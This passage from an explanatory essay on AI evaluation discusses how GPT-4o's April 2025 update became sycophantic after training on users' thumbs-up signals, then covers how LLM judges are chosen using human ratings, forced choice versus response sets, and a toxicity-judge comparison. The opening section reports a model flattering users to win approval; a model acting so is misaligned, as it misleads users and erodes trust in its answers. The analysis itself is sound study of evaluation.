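OpenAI's fuller account, *expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update of 25 April added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside other changes, including memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company added, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

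So user feedback was one of several factors, and these statements don't claim that it would have caused the problem alone. A news summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, goes further, reporting that the company attributed the problem to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

Feedback also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI gives promising models to a small number of users and compares their clicks, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company went ahead because these tests were positive, although some testers had found the model slightly "off". OpenAI informally calls these testers' assessments "vibe checks", and a passage quoted by Willison (2025) describes them as a way to catch problems that the user tests might miss.

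The user tests were a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on users' immediate approval. A flattering reply could earn a thumbs-up in both training and testing.

Knowing who had clicked wouldn't have solved this problem. A user who enjoys flattery may approve of a flattering reply to their own message, so even a separate reward model for each user could reward it. In the Pell Grant example, by contrast, pooling hides a minority with different needs. The GPT-4o case is evidence about short-term approval as a target and shows little about how averaging treats disagreement. Clicks can still be useful as a measure, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

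### From raters to an answer key

To check LLM judges, testers collect several human ratings for each output in a sample. They combine each output's ratings, often by majority vote, into a single "gold label" that doesn't record who the raters were. Several candidate judges then rate the same outputs, and the testers use the one that agrees best with the labels to rate new outputs. People who read the resulting scores don't see the human raters whose ratings determined the choice of judge.

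If the testers use the mean of the original ten raters as the label, explanation A gets 3.5 and B gets 3. A judge that rates like the experts is off by 1.5 points on A, and so is a judge that rates like the novices. A judge that gives A 3.5 scores perfectly on it, though none of the ten people gave that rating.

### Forced choice and response sets

A rating form can also lose part of a rater's opinion before the testers combine the ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rater finds several answers reasonable but the form accepts only one. For example, a rater asked whether a comment is toxic may accept both "yes" and "no", because the comment would be offensive in some settings and harmless in others. The paper proposes letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which it calls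 a response set. The psychiatrists could have used this option for replies that partly fitted both a 2 and a 4.

Forcing a choice does the most damage when people and language models choose differently in cases where both answers seem acceptable. Suppose raters who accept both answers usually choose "no", while a judge that accepts both usually chooses "yes". They will appear to disagree even though they interpret the comment the same way, and the testers may choose a worse judge that happens to answer "no".

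An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates the sources of variation in the ratings of one output:

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^{*}) .$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ lists the share of raters who would give each response set if they were careful, so it reflects their real differences of opinion. The matrix $E$ adds careless errors, and $F$ adds the effect of having to choose one answer. The result, $O$, is the share of raters who choose each answer on an ordinary form.

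Suppose 20% of raters accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no" and 50% accept both, but the form allows only one answer. If those who accept both choose "yes" a fifth of the time, the form records 30% for "yes", although 70% consider it reasonable. Now suppose each rater also has a 10% chance of carelessly answering as if they belonged to one of the other two groups, with each equally likely. The recorded share rises only to 31.5%, so in this example careless errors distort the result much less than the forced choice does.

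Testers usually can't tell from the recorded answers which answers each rater would accept. If 30% of raters choose "yes", it could be that 30% accept only "yes" and 70% accept only "no", or that some accept both and had to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, testers can recover this information from forced choices only if the form has an option for each possible set of acceptable answers, such as "both are reasonable".

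In simulations, collecting three ratings per output instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. A form with an option for every response set did as well with one rating per output as an ordinary form did with three.

Response sets record a rater's uncertainty but not who the rater is, so the 70% who accept "yes" for one comment may be different people from the 70% who accept it for the next. The model also assumes that all raters make errors at the same rates and resolve double answers in the same way, so it leaves out the personal habits that Rasch models estimate.

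### Choosing a judge of toxicity

The earlier version of the paper compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic online comments. The existing human data came from a forced-choice form and combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers tried values from 0 to 0.4 for $\beta$, the probability that someone who gave this combined answer would also have accepted "toxic", rather than collecting response sets from people.

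In simplified form, if a share $p$ of raters chose a toxic label, the share who would accept one is $p + \beta(1-p)$. If 40% of raters called a comment toxic and $\beta$ is 0.3, then 58% would accept a toxic label. That is above the study's cutoff of one half, so a filter would remove the comment. The table shows how often two of the judges matched people's decisions about whether to remove a comment.

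| $\beta$ | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The usual method selects the judge that most often agrees with the majority's forced choice. It selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 at every value of $\beta$. That is the best of the five judges when $\beta$ is 0.2 or below, but at 0.3 it performs 34% worse than Mistral Small, which Guerdan and colleagues select by comparing the removal decisions directly.

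The 34% therefore depends on an assumption about what raters would have accepted. The researchers consider 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and none of the five values comes from people.

Response sets didn't always lead to a better choice of judge. Choosing the judge with the smallest squared error on response sets gave one that scored 0.79 at $\beta = 0.3$, but at $\beta = 0$ it gave Mistral Small, which scored 0.06. Mistral Small's scores would also fit a judge that flagged nearly every comment, because more comments count as toxic as $\beta$ rises. Such a judge would agree with people at 0.4 but be useless as a filter.

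The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by standard methods performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the typical gap may be smaller.

A badly chosen judge can mismeasure the share of toxic outputs even if nobody trains a chatbot on its ratings. In the toxicity study, raising $\beta$ from 0 to just 0.05 doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic. Testers could find out which value of $\beta$ is closer to the truth by asking some raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable.
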